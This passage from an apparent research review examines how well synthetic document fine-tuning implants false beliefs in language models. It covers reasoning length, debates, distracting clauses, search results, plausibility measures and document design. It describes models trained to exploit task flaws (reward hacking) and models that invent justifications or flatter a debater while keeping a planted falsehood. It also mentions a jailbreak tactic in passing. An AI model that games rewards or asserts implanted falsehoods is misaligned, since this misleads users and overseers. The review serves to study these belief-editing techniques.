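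Marks then asked whether a narrower statement would avoid the problem, such as one saying that the false material was confined to virology textbooks. The experiments with warnings resolve only part of this question. They indicate that a developer could disclose the use of SDF without undoing most plausible implanted claims, and that disclosure would therefore do little to help the model correct them. The belief rate covers only questions about the implanted claim, so it can't show whether the model becomes less trusting in general.

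Another researcher in the discussion doubted that any questioning would be reliable with powerful models that understand their situation, and proposed a stricter test. Researchers would teach a model 100 false claims, train it to tell 50 of them from true ones, and see whether it could then pick out the other 50. This training gives the model a strong incentive to use any trace that distinguishes the false claims, even if it wouldn't mention that trace when asked. The researcher expected the models in the April study to be able to pick out the remaining false claims.

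## Longer reasoning and larger models

A model warned that its training contained falsehoods still has to find the false claim by itself, and it may need time to do that. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. They can build on what they have already written, so they can recall a fact, work out what would follow from it and notice a conflict with something else they know. A model that answers at once has to rely on what it recalls first, which after SDF is usually the implanted claim.

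Even a weak tendency to notice contradictions should add up. Suppose that each step of reasoning has an independent chance $p$ of turning up a contradiction that changes the model's mind. The chance that it has dropped the claim after $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2 per cent, that chance is about 18 per cent after 10 steps and 45 per cent after 30. The belief rate should then fall steadily as the reasoning gets longer.

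*ThinkEval* (2025) points out that earlier evaluations of edited models didn't check whether a model could recover an edited-out fact through several steps of reasoning, and it proposes a test that does.

### Four ways to lengthen the reasoning

Slocum and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They implanted six claims (two egregious falsehoods, two subtle ones and two about events before the cutoff) and asked the model open-ended questions, varying how much it reasoned before answering.

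The researchers lengthened the reasoning in four ways. With separate sets of prompts, they told the model to think in 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps, to give increasingly long and rigorous analysis from first principles, or to think aloud for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day. The model has no clock, so the stated time could only suggest how much to write. The fourth method, budget forcing, controlled the length directly. The researchers cut off reasoning that exceeded a fixed number of tokens, and if the model tried to finish early, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning so that it had to continue.

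All the prompts also told the model to think critically about the question, how reliable its knowledge was, and possible contradictions with other facts. The belief rate still hardly changed, and none of the four methods lowered it consistently. The result was similar for each class of claim, including the egregious ones.

The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 900 English words. Beyond that, Qwen repeated its earlier statements until it reached the token limit, so a larger budget would not have produced more reasoning.

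This is a low limit for a reasoning model. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) reports that R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller reasoning model, averaged about 1,400 to 1,500 tokens per response on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The Qwen experiment therefore allowed about as much reasoning as a model might do on a routine question. It can't show what would happen in a model that reasons productively for much longer.

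### Changing sides partway through

Slocum and colleagues looked for chains of thought that started with the false account and ended with the true one, which would be common if longer reasoning exposed false beliefs. They found such reversals in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. Qwen rarely abandoned a position it had taken early in its reasoning.

In the few reversals, the model usually moved from the false account to the true one on egregious claims, and the other way on more plausible claims. Perhaps longer reasoning gave it more chances to recall supporting details from the synthetic documents, and when the claim was plausible, nothing else it knew counted strongly against them.

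Small effects in opposite directions could cancel out and leave the average over all six claims flat, but there were too few reversals for either effect to have been large.

One published chain of thought shows how a false belief can survive even when the model recalls the truth. The implanted claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). Qwen's reasoning mentioned both temperatures and acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, but concluded that 450°F was best. In terms of the calculation above, the reasoning turned up a contradiction but did not correct the belief.

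This may be because the training text, judging by a published example, presents 450°F as the standard among professional bakers. A model that has learned this can accept that most recipes use 350°F and still treat them as advice for amateurs. Models only occasionally weighed the two explicitly, though, and did so mainly in the longer reasoning chains.

A model can also appear to check a claim without testing it against anything. Sutradhar and Roger published an example in which they prompted Qwen3-8B with the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. Asked for the company's age, the model "remembered" the false date and subtracted it from 2023. Its reasoning then included a step to confirm the founding year, but that step only repeated that Gates had founded the company in 1995, so more checks of the same kind would not have helped.

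### The remark in the April study

These results seem to conflict with a remark by Wang and colleagues in April 2025 that models recover the true fact better when allowed to reason about their beliefs. That remark is based on the side-by-side comparison, which lets the model reason but also shows it the full true account and asks which account is true. Any of these three features could explain why models did better on the comparison than on multiple-choice questions.

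The October experiments help separate the effect of extra reasoning from the effect of seeing the true account and being asked to judge it. On open-ended questions, Qwen kept the false claims however long it reasoned. When Slocum and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in the side-by-side comparison, the score again changed little. At least in Qwen, then, seeing and judging the true account probably matters more than extra reasoning.

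The remark could still be right about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because neither study varied how long that model reasoned. The April study included a reasoning model, R1 Distill 70B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, but did not report what happened when that model reasoned for longer.

### Two explanations for the lack of effect

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that SDF may produce beliefs that withstand reasoning. The second is that nobody has trained current models to use their reasoning to question their beliefs. Reasoning training typically rewards correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where doubting a basic fact rarely helps.

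If the second explanation is right, the result could change with the next generation of models, because developers might try to improve models' judgement by training them to question their beliefs. But the researchers also suggest that challenging deeply held factual beliefs may be of little use in most tasks, so future training might not encourage it much.

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* offers some evidence for both explanations. Wang, Li and colleagues planted false answers by a cruder method than SDF. They took multiple-choice questions that a model could already answer correctly and trained it to give a particular wrong answer to each. They then let the model reason and counted how often it gave the planted answer.

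Reasoning often overcame this training. In some cases the researchers stopped the reasoning after each step and measured which answer the model favoured. The model favoured the planted answer at first, then shifted towards the original answer as it reasoned. Larger models resisted the planted answers better than smaller ones. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, also resisted better than models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

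The imitator models more often invented a justification for the planted answer. Before training on the wrong answer, for example, R1-Qwen-7B correctly placed the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, in the matrix of the mitochondrion. Afterward, it argued at length for the space between the mitochondrion's membranes, double-checked this and wrote that it was "pretty sure".

The group's tests included Qwen3-32B, which kept its false beliefs after SDF. The contrast fits the first explanation, because planting an answer to one question doesn't change what the model knows about related facts, and it can use those facts to work out the truth. Synthetic documents also teach false supporting facts, so the model may reason correctly from false premises. However, the two studies used different questions and tests, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

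The same study suggests that training can change how much a model relies on a stored answer. In one test, the researchers planted a wrong answer and inserted a hint towards a different wrong answer into the model's reasoning. R1-Llama-8B gave the planted answer 38 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic questions, and 26 per cent afterwards. This gives some support to the second explanation, although the model was being trained to solve problems, not to doubt its beliefs.

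Practice at reasoning may not be enough by itself to remove implanted beliefs. Wang and colleagues further fine-tuned SDF-trained models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and belief in the implanted claims did not fall. They were testing whether unrelated training would dislodge the claims, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training that deliberately rewards self-criticism.

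A useful control would test whether longer reasoning corrects ordinary misconceptions that Qwen3-32B picked up in pretraining. If it corrected those but not the implanted claims, SDF would be producing beliefs that are unusually hard to correct. If it corrected neither, the limitation would lie in how the model reasons, and the experiment would provide little evidence about SDF.

### The effect of model size

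The two main studies found no sign that larger models are better at resisting false claims, even though larger models have learned more facts that contradict them.

| Models | Claims tested | Belief as models get larger or more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, from 1 to 72 billion parameters | Two egregious, two subtle, two before the cutoff | Flat on open-ended questions, rising on multiple choice and the side-by-side comparison |
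| GPT-4.1 series | False facts taught through synthetic conversations | Rising, and strongest in GPT-4.1 itself |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Egregious | Roughly constant overall |
| A family of models differing only in scale | Egregious | Flat or rising on multiple choice and the side-by-side comparison |

The first two rows come from Slocum and colleagues, and the last two from Wang and colleagues. Scores on open-ended questions stayed flat partly because even small models scored close to the maximum, which left larger ones little room to score higher. The test could still have shown a decline in larger models, but their scores did not fall.

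Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from the same amount of fine-tuning data. A larger model may therefore learn more from the 40,000 documents, and this could outweigh its stronger knowledge of the truth.

Differences between model families complicate the comparison. The researchers developed their procedure by testing it on Llama 3 70B, which had the highest belief scores. Claims may be easier to implant in that model, or the researchers may have tuned the procedure to suit it. Scores on the two harder question tests were sometimes about 20 per cent lower for Gemma, and for Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode turned off. If reasoning exposed false claims, Qwen 3 should score lower with that mode on.

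The GPT-4.1 results need similar care. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't accept plain documents, so the researchers trained these models on invented conversations between a user and an assistant. In April, Wang and colleagues had worked around the same restriction by placing each document in the assistant's reply, which implanted claims more strongly but greatly reduced GPT-4o-mini's general abilities. The trend within the GPT-4.1 series is therefore more informative than a comparison with Llama. The family whose models share an architecture and training data and differ only in scale avoids most of these problems.

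Wang and colleagues themselves warned that more advanced models might still recover the truth through careful introspection, knowledge of the technique or a better understanding of the world. A model might need to reach a certain level of ability first, and a flat trend among weaker models wouldn't show where that level is.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the reasoning-length experiment on a reasoning model released in 2026. The closest work used SDF for other purposes. Sutradhar and Roger measured all their belief rates with reasoning turned on, including those for ordinary SDF models, but did not vary how long the models reasoned. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* covered several reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5, but did not test whether longer reasoning weakened the claims. The Llama model that Jose and Stastny used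 is not a reasoning model.

Two results from 2026 hint that newer or more capable models could be harder to deceive, but neither involves SDF. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that targeted edits to a model's weights work less well on reasoning models than on general-purpose ones. Such edits often fail in any model, so the result is weak evidence about how SDF would perform.

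The other result comes from Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-based method, which they also tried on the larger Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or more false claims, this model went along with a new claim in its prompt about 90 per cent of the time, but it usually cited the prompt as its source. It went along with the claim without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of responses. SDF gives a model no prompt to cite, so a larger model might not be able to trace an implanted claim to its source in the same way.

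## Argument and contrary evidence

Users and web pages can give a model information that longer reasoning alone cannot. In the 2025 tests, an opponent's arguments and facts that conflicted with the implanted claim rarely shifted a model's belief in plausible claims. The true account shifted it sharply when it came from a source that looked authoritative.

### Four turns against an opponent

Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argue with their fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. Each conversation began with an ordinary open-ended question and ran for four turns. The researchers told Claude to point out contradictions that the implanted claim caused and to convince Llama that the claim was false. A judge then scored Llama's position in the usual way.

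Llama kept the implanted beliefs across most plausibility classes, and the weak results were again among the egregious claims. It often pushed back, citing details from the universe context and trying to persuade Claude that Claude was wrong. Prompted models often abandoned the claim.

As in the critique test, the result is least informative for events after the knowledge cutoff, because Claude may not have known the truth about them either, unless the researchers supplied it. One such event, an attack on Minnesota legislators, took place in June 2025, the month after Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet.

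### The Kansas debate

The first question in the published debate about Kansas is whether the 2022 vote kept or removed the abortion protections in the state constitution. Llama answered that the vote had removed them, with 52 per cent in favour, and that a six-week ban had taken effect immediately.

Claude objected that such a narrow result could hardly be a decisive victory with immediate legal consequences, and that constitutional amendments usually need a broader mandate. Llama, which had not called the victory decisive, replied that the matter was "more nuanced" and used the universe context to explain the result, citing high turnout in rural counties and a campaign that promised "reasonable restrictions".

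Claude then called the margin razor-thin and suggested that random variation in turnout could explain it. Llama thanked Claude for the analysis and added that the amendment's backers had planned their legal strategy in advance, and that this was why the ban took effect so quickly. The universe context mentions no such plan. By the third challenge, Claude was itself treating the amendment's "narrow passage" as a fact and discussing its influence on other states. Llama praised Claude's "meticulous analysis" and repeated the false result.

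Llama's tone was conciliatory throughout. It agreed that the electorate was divided, that the campaign's message was strategic and that the legal position was still unsettled, but it never retracted its claim about the result.

The prompted model began its own debate with the same false result. It first defended the result, then apologised but still insisted that the amendment had passed. After the third challenge, it admitted trying to "force a narrative that doesn't entirely add up" and promised more accurate information in future, but it never said that voters had rejected the amendment. A judge might well call such an answer ambiguous, which would exclude it from the belief rate.

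The two models faced different arguments. Claude told the prompted model that the true outcome might differ from the one it was claiming, but never suggested this to the fine-tuned model. Some of the difference between the two transcripts may therefore come from Claude's arguments.

### What the opponent left out

Claude did not mention in either debate that 59 per cent of voters had rejected the amendment, or that its real name was "Value Them Both". It argued only that the story was hard to believe, and its arguments were weak. Kansas needs only a simple majority of voters to amend its constitution, so 52 per cent would have been enough. The United Kingdom voted by 52 to 48 to leave the European Union in 2016, and the narrow margin is no reason to think that the vote went the other way. A model that correctly remembered a real 52–48 result should have resisted Claude's arguments, as Llama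 did.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the point more exact. Let $C$ be the implanted claim, $R$ the reference claim and $E$ whatever the model has just read. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}$$

By Bayes' rule, a model should update its odds on an implanted claim by multiplying its prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the new material would be if the implanted claim were true with how likely it would be if the rival claim were true. If the claims are about whether an amendment passed, an opponent told to object can complain about a narrow margin in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should barely change.

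Claude, the opponent in the debates, was instructed to look for contradictions. An inverse-cube law of gravity causes many contradictions, while a false election result causes few. Egregious claims therefore gave Claude better material for its arguments, which may explain part of the gap between the classes of claims. Some of Claude's arguments were also incomplete, because its messages sometimes break off mid-sentence in the published debates.

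Claude had evidently read the false account, since it brought up the opposition's heavy spending before the prompted model had mentioned any. It is less clear whether Claude also had the true account. Jose and Stastny adapted the debate to test their implanted belief about reward hacking, and they gave the opponent both accounts. Their fine-tuned Llama still took the implanted view significantly more often than the unmodified model did.

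That result makes it less likely that SDF beliefs survive debate only because the opponent doesn't know the truth. But an opponent can have the true account without quoting it, and no single fact could refute a belief that is partly a value judgement. The debates support a fairly narrow finding, that a capable opponent usually couldn't get Llama to abandon a plausible claim by attacking the claim's coherence.

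### Facts that conflict with the claim

In another test, Slocum and colleagues challenged the model with facts about the outside world that indirectly contradicted the implanted claim. For Kansas, such a fact might be that clinics in the state still provided abortions well after six weeks of pregnancy in 2023. This is better evidence than a complaint about the margin, because that fact is much easier to explain if voters rejected the amendment.

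The fine-tuned models kept their claims and often defended them with vague remarks, such as that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding". Such remarks let a model accept the outside fact and keep the claim without explaining how both can be true.

Sometimes the details in a universe context also give the model a better answer to an objection. The Kansas context includes the detail that legal challenges continued after the vote, so a model could reply that a court had suspended the ban. People defend beliefs in the same way, by giving up a less important assumption instead of the belief itself.

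A model could go from firmly asserting a false belief to evading the question and still keep a high belief rate, if the judge marked its vaguest attempts to reconcile the belief with contrary evidence as ambiguous.

In one of their questions about New York as the capital of Canada, Sutradhar and Roger cited official Canadian sources that list Ottawa as the capital and asked how this fitted with the false account. This wording invites a model to reconcile the two accounts, which may make it easier for the model to keep the false claim than if it were asked directly which account is right.

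### Distracting clauses

A fine-tuned model might have learned only to give the false answer when prompted with a direct question or a familiar keyword. If so, distracting the model might interrupt this response and lead it to answer from its older knowledge. People trying to bypass a model's safety training similarly surround a forbidden request with unrelated but provocative material.

Slocum and colleagues added 2, 3, 5 or 10 distracting clauses to their questions. The belief rate of the fine-tuned models did not fall, and the researchers concluded that synthetic document fine-tuning does more than teach a reflexive response.

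The test rules out some reflexes better than others. The clauses gave the model no reason to doubt the claim, and the question still named its subject, so a reflex triggered by a keyword could still have produced the false answer. Translation is a better check for keyword reflexes because it changes most of the words. When the researchers asked their questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, the models gave the false answers as often as in English, even though all the training documents were in English.

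### A web page with the true account

None of these challenges had to include the true account. To test the effect of including it, Slocum and colleagues presented the model as an agent, a system that can use tools to carry out a task. They asked it an open-ended question and wrote the beginning of its response, in which it called a web search tool and received the full universe context for the reference claim. The model then completed its answer.

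Belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. A single search result did what four turns of argument usually had not.

The content of the page can't be the whole explanation, because in the side-by-side comparison the model reads the same true account and still often prefers the false one if the implanted claim is plausible. That comparison shows both accounts and presents neither as more reliable, whereas in the search test the true account appears alone, as a search result.

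The test is also an imperfect model of ordinary use. The researchers decided that a search was necessary, but a model that is confident of the Kansas result might never look it up on its own. The invented page was unusually helpful because it set out the true account in several detailed paragraphs. Real search results might be short or out of date, or contradict one another.

### The same search with a false page

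The drop after the search could mean that SDF beliefs are fragile, or that models follow search results whatever they believed before. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave the same test to the original Llama without fine-tuning and had the search tool return the *false* account.

The original model often adopted the falsehood, even when its training had given it the correct information. For most kinds of claim, the false page moved it about as far towards the false account as the true page had moved the fine-tuned models towards the truth. The researchers concluded that the drop in the fine-tuned models came mainly from a general sensitivity to authoritative text in the context, which is all the text the model takes as input when it answers.

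Bayes' rule shows why the control is necessary. Suppose a model gives the implanted claim odds of 99 to 1 and treats a page with the true account as 1,000 times more likely to appear if that account is true than if the claim is. Reading the page changes the odds to 99 to 1,000, so the model's confidence in the claim falls from 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. An unmodified model that was equally confident in the truth, and gave a false page the same weight, would end up about 91 per cent confident in the falsehood. In both cases, a firm belief is reversed because the model treats the source as reliable.

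By this measure, contrary evidence displaced implanted beliefs in most classes about as easily as it displaced Llama's genuine knowledge. This counts in favour of SDF, although the comparison means little for events after the knowledge cutoff.

The control doesn't show that either model's underlying beliefs changed. After running a search, a model may treat its task as reporting the results, and so repeat the page's account whether or not that account matches its beliefs.

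### Which sources move the model most

Slocum and colleagues also varied the source while keeping the content the same. They placed the whole true account in the system prompt, a user message, or a search result, and varied how confident and authoritative the user sounded. They ran the same test with false accounts. Every version changed the model's answers substantially, but some sources had more influence than others.

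| What the fine-tuned model encounters | What it learns about the truth | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting clauses | Nothing | None |
| A conflicting outside fact | One fact that fits the truth better | Little |
| Four-turn debate | Objections, perhaps without the true account | Little, except on some egregious claims |
| True account in the system prompt | Everything | Substantial |
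| True account from a user | Everything | Larger, and growing with the user's apparent authority |
| True account from a web search | Everything | Largest |

The order of the first three rows is approximate because the researchers did not rank those tests against one another. Those rows differ more clearly from the last three, since detailed evidence worked much better than pointing out contradictions or arguing.

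The system prompt's low rank fits the April 2025 results from Wang and colleagues, where a true account in the system prompt had little effect on open-ended answers. Models may treat a system prompt partly as a role to play, and a search result as information about the world. Position could also matter, because the system prompt comes before the whole conversation, while the search result comes immediately before the answer, in a response where the model appears to have requested it. The ranking may therefore reflect more than how much the model trusts each source.

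A user can also claim authority without offering any evidence. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking a model about a claim and then telling the model twice that it was wrong. The first rebuttal appealed to "reliable sources and common knowledge", and the second mentioned authoritative references without naming or quoting any. They counted a claim as held only if the model asserted it at the start and again after both rebuttals.

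When faced with rebuttals, versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on synthetic documents maintained their claims more often than models given the claims in a prompt. The scoring is stricter than the usual belief rate because it counts evasive answers as failures instead of excluding them. But the rebuttals contained nothing the model could check, so the test measures resistance to social pressure more than to evidence.

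### Agents that read the web

Wang and colleagues had warned in April 2025 that an agent in regular contact with outside information might gradually correct its implanted beliefs. The search experiment suggests that an agent could also correct them suddenly if it finds one detailed page.

If an agent acts on a search result that contradicts its implanted belief, the belief no longer has its intended effect, whether because it was fragile or because the agent trusts search results. It matters little to someone relying on the belief that the original model is just as easily swayed. Slocum and colleagues therefore advise keeping models trained with synthetic document fine-tuning, especially autonomous agents, away from comprehensive and detailed evidence against their implanted claims.

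How practical this is depends on the claim. The result of the Kansas vote is public, so an agent with a search tool would almost certainly find it if it looked. A false belief about a laboratory's security would be harder to check on the public web, though an agent working inside the laboratory might find the truth in internal documents. Overwriting dangerous knowledge raises a similar difficulty, and Wang and colleagues left open whether a model with tools could still help someone who wanted the correct instructions.

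Like a system prompt, a web page affects the model only while the page, or something the model wrote after reading it, remains in the context. A new conversation starts with the implanted belief intact. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could write the correction down, but the correction would then work only while the note was in the context.

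## Why implausible claims give way first

In most of these tests, models kept plausible implanted claims when someone questioned or contradicted them. They also asserted many egregious claims when simply asked about them, but gave those up much more often when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues sorted claims into classes partly by how hard they thought each would be to implant, so it is partly circular to say that egregious claims fail because they are implausible. To explain the failures, researchers need to measure plausibility before training and then compare it with the results.

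### Measuring plausibility before training

Slocum and colleagues tried two measures on all 24 claims, using the model as it was before SDF. For one, they asked the model to rate each claim from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), with 5 meaning false but conceivable.

The other measure relied on the multiple-choice questions. Instead of asking for a rating, the researchers recorded how much probability the model gave to each option. If $f_i$ is the probability of the false option in question $i$ and $t_i$ is the probability of the true one, the plausibility of a claim with $n$ questions is roughly

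$$x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{f_i}{f_i+t_i}$$

A value of zero means the model was certain of the false option every time, and the value becomes more negative as the claim becomes less plausible. Because the formula averages logarithms, a single very low probability lowers the value sharply. If the model gives the false option a probability of 0.5 on one question and 0.001 on another, the ordinary average is about 0.25, but the formula gives the same result as if both probabilities were about 0.022.

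The model's own ratings predicted the success of SDF rather weakly. Its option probabilities before training did much better. On most measures of belief, a curve fitted to those probabilities accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how well the claims took hold ($r^2$ near 0.6).

The option probabilities may predict better because they capture smaller differences than the ratings do. Two claims that a model treats as impossible will both be rated 1, even if their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001. The option probabilities also compare the implanted claim directly with the reference claim, as the belief tests do.

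Slocum and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, known as a fractional logit, to the results:

$$\text{predicted belief rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $z$ is a score that rises with the plausibility of the claim. The curve levels off at both ends, so it never predicts belief rates below zero or above 100 per cent, as a straight line eventually would. It implies that extra plausibility makes little difference to claims the model accepts easily or almost always rejects. In between, a small difference in plausibility can determine whether the model believes a claim. The curve has only one adjustable parameter, so it can't bend to fit individual claims.

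The $r^2$ value probably overstates how much plausibility affects the training itself. The fit predicts belief after training, but the unmodified model already favoured many of the after-cutoff claims, so those claims would fit the curve even if training had no effect. Fitting the other 19 claims separately, or predicting the gain in belief instead of its final level, would be a stricter test.

The figure is also imprecise because it is based on 24 claims. If it were an ordinary correlation from a random sample of that size, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.8.

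### How many documents a claim needs

Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The standard set of 40,000 documents is 4 to 20 times that size. Belief in egregious claims kept growing beyond 10,000 documents, even when measured with direct questions.

Wang and colleagues also found that training on more documents strengthened the implanted beliefs in every model they tried. Extra passes over the same documents had the same effect in Llama 3.3 70B.

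Repeating documents is a poor substitute for adding new ones when the claim is egregious. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of distinct documents. They trained on each document about 20 times when there were 2,000 and once when there were 40,000. Implanting the more plausible claims worked just as well with far fewer distinct documents. But for the claim about "ignore" comments, the belief rate on open-ended questions fell from 80 per cent with 40,000 documents to 50 per cent with 2,000. Extra passes helped in the April study because they added training, whereas here they replaced new text.

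Moderate repetition can work well for other kinds of claim. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* reports experiments with a fixed budget of about 20.5 million tokens, in which models made one, three, five or seven passes over the documents. Three passes often gave the best results, even though the budget then covered only about 3,200 distinct documents, compared with 9,600 for a single pass. The experiments measured how well models recalled and used the information, not whether they defended it. One example claim is that European regulators prefer defensive programming, which a model would have little reason to doubt.

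An egregious claim may need varied documents because each new one can address a different objection. A new article on "ignore" comments might explain why managers tolerate the practice, while repeated training on an old article mostly helps the model memorise its wording. No experiment has tested this directly.

More training can also make up for having fewer trainable parameters. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the rank of the LoRA matrices from 64 to 1, one pass over the 40,000 documents produced much weaker belief than usual, but ten passes produced strong belief.

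### Consistency matters more than realism

To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with poor drafts that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise these same drafts in several separate ways, each with a different aim. Making the documents consistent with the universe context led to much stronger belief, and so did stating the claim more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic helped far less.

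Wang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. Models rated the revised documents as more consistent with the universe context but less realistic than the unrevised ones, yet the revised documents implanted claims better. A bug they later reported also supports this conclusion, since it weakened belief by letting contradictions into the drafts. They also found that synthetic documents taught models about true recent events roughly as well as the same number of tokens of real news coverage.

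The apparent authority of the sources also mattered little in the experiments, whether the documents named famous institutions, fictional ones or none. Earlier research, however, had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources more.

The training objective helps explain these results. The model learns to predict the text of the documents, so a document that states the true law of gravity trains the model to predict that law, however realistic the document is. If one document in ten stated the true law and nothing else in the text distinguished it, a model that had learned the documents perfectly would state the true law a tenth of the time. Such lapses should weaken an egregious false claim more than a plausible one, because they reinforce something the model already knows well.

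The form of the text still has some effect. Slocum and colleagues also tried explanatory passages that stated the claim directly, without imitating a news report or a textbook. These worked less well than the same number of tokens of ordinary synthetic documents.

### An illustration in log-odds

A simple calculation shows how a model can assert two claims equally readily and then abandon only one of them. It is an illustration and not a model of what happens inside the network. It uses log-odds, which turn a probability $p$ into a quantity with no upper or lower limit:

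$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. Adding one to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so adding ten multiplies them by about 22,000.

Suppose a model initially gives a plausible claim a probability of 0.2 and an egregious claim a probability of 0.0001. Training adds 10 units to both, and a later challenge takes 3 units away.

| | Plausible claim | Egregious claim |
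|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Log-odds before training | −1.4 | −9.2 |
| Log-odds after training | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability after training | 0.9998 | 0.69 |
| Log-odds after the challenge | 5.6 | −2.2 |
| Probability after the challenge | 0.996 | 0.10 |

After training, the model assigns both claims a probability above 0.5. If it answers with whichever account it rates as more likely, it will assert both, and an open-ended question won't reveal how much their probabilities differ. The challenge barely affects the plausible claim but lowers the egregious one's probability from 0.69 to 0.10. Even a challenge of a single unit would bring the egregious claim below 0.5.

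Both claims face the same challenge in the example. In practice, egregious claims may face stronger challenges, as they probably did in the debates, so the gap could be wider than in the example.

The assumption that training adds the same amount to both claims is more doubtful. Training makes larger changes when the model predicts the text badly, so an egregious claim should gain more at first and, with enough documents, nearly catch up with the more plausible one. More documents do strengthen egregious claims, but after 40,000 documents they were still much weaker under pressure. A low starting probability may therefore not fully explain their weakness.

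### What the old knowledge consists of

One explanation is that pretraining contains far more text against an implausible claim than fine-tuning contains for it. Jose and Stastny suggest this may be why their documents failed to break the link between reward hacking and other bad behaviour. Their model was trained on at most hundreds of millions of tokens of synthetic text, while pretraining involves hundreds of billions or trillions.

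Those totals exaggerate the imbalance, because most pretraining text has nothing to do with the claim. Twenty million tokens about the Kansas vote might well exceed all the text about it in Llama's pretraining data, while the inverse-square law appears in many textbooks and worked problems. This would explain why additional documents help most in implanting egregious claims.

But the amount of contradicting text in pretraining does not by itself explain well why some egregious claims give way. One of the 24 is that honeybees defending their colony can fly at more than 80 miles an hour and sometimes break the sound barrier. Another is that the Great Wall of China continues under the Pacific to the coast of California. Few people have denied either claim, so pretraining probably contained little text that directly contradicts them. To reject them, a model has to use related facts about insects,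 walls and oceans.

Those two claims fit better with the explanation that egregious claims conflict with more of the model's other knowledge. If Kansas had passed the amendment, a few laws and news stories would be different, and the universe context can cover most of them. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, much of astronomy would be different, and the documents can't cover all of it, so the model will still have knowledge that counts against the claim.

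This could also explain why the model in the critique test found the error without being shown the true law, since a model that has learned many related facts has many ways to detect an error. The reasoning experiments might have tested this, but their only examples of egregious claims were the ones about cakes and "ignore" comments. Each describes what people in one trade do and has few consequences outside that trade.

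How much text there is about a claim is hard to separate from how closely the claim is connected to others, because the two usually go together. People write a great deal about the laws of physics partly because so much else depends on them. Jose and Stastny faced the same difficulty with reward hacking, which they noted may be both unusually common in pretraining text and unusually closely tied to ideas about misbehaviour. They said their experiments didn't establish what makes some associations so hard to override.

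Their comparison experiment does suggest that a belief is harder to implant when it conflicts with what the model already knows, whatever form the conflict takes. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge an act by its results. The original model didn't strongly associate the two. When later training taught the model to exploit flaws in its tasks, it also gave consequentialist reasons significantly more often. These documents were enough to create a new link, though about 56,000 had failed to break the existing one between reward hacking and misbehaviour. The two sets of documents differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact.

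Researchers could test whether a claim's low probability before training or its conflicts with other facts make it easier to dislodge. They would choose claims to which the model gives similar probabilities before training. Some would conflict with a single well-known fact, such as the date of a famous battle, and others with many less familiar facts. If the number of conflicts matters, the claims that conflict with only one fact should survive challenges better.

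### Whether the old knowledge remains available

Strong knowledge from pretraining matters partly because SDF does not seem to erase it. Wang and colleagues concluded from the side-by-side comparison that models "maintain some awareness of the truth" about highly implausible claims. If so, a challenge may help the model use knowledge it already has, without needing to teach it anything new.

A surprising result from Slocum and colleagues supports this idea. They took models already trained with SDF and added the persuasive system prompts they had written for the prompted model, which stated the same false claims. Belief rose slightly for subtle and before-cutoff claims but fell significantly for egregious ones. If belief depended only on how much support a claim had received, it should have risen for the egregious claims too.

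Perhaps stating the inverse-cube law openly leads the model to examine it, as the critique test did, and the model then falls back on what it knew before. Its earlier knowledge of the Kansas result is weaker or harder to reach, so stating the false claim openly doesn't weaken the belief. Disclaimers on training documents also weakened belief mainly in the egregious claims.

The prompt may also have lowered belief because it was as persuasive as Claude could make it. An elaborate case for an absurd claim might make a model less likely to believe it. A model might also treat a claim in its instructions as something the developer wants it to say, and keep that claim separate from its existing knowledge. In the April study, prompting an unmodified model worked at least as well as SDF for plausible claims, but much worse for egregious ones.

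To help decide between these possibilities, researchers could mention the law of gravity in the system prompt without saying what the law is. If belief in the inverse-cube law still fell, drawing attention to the subject would be enough to bring back the older knowledge. If it didn't, the persuasive statement would be what caused the drop.

The most likely explanation for why egregious claims do worse is that models retain much of what they learned in pretraining, and recover it most easily when a large body of text or many related facts support it. Retention alone can't explain the difference, because the trained model may also retain the true result of the Kansas vote. The evidence for retention is fairly good in the case of gravity. The relative importance of the amount of text and the related facts is unknown.

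### Recent events and implausible ones

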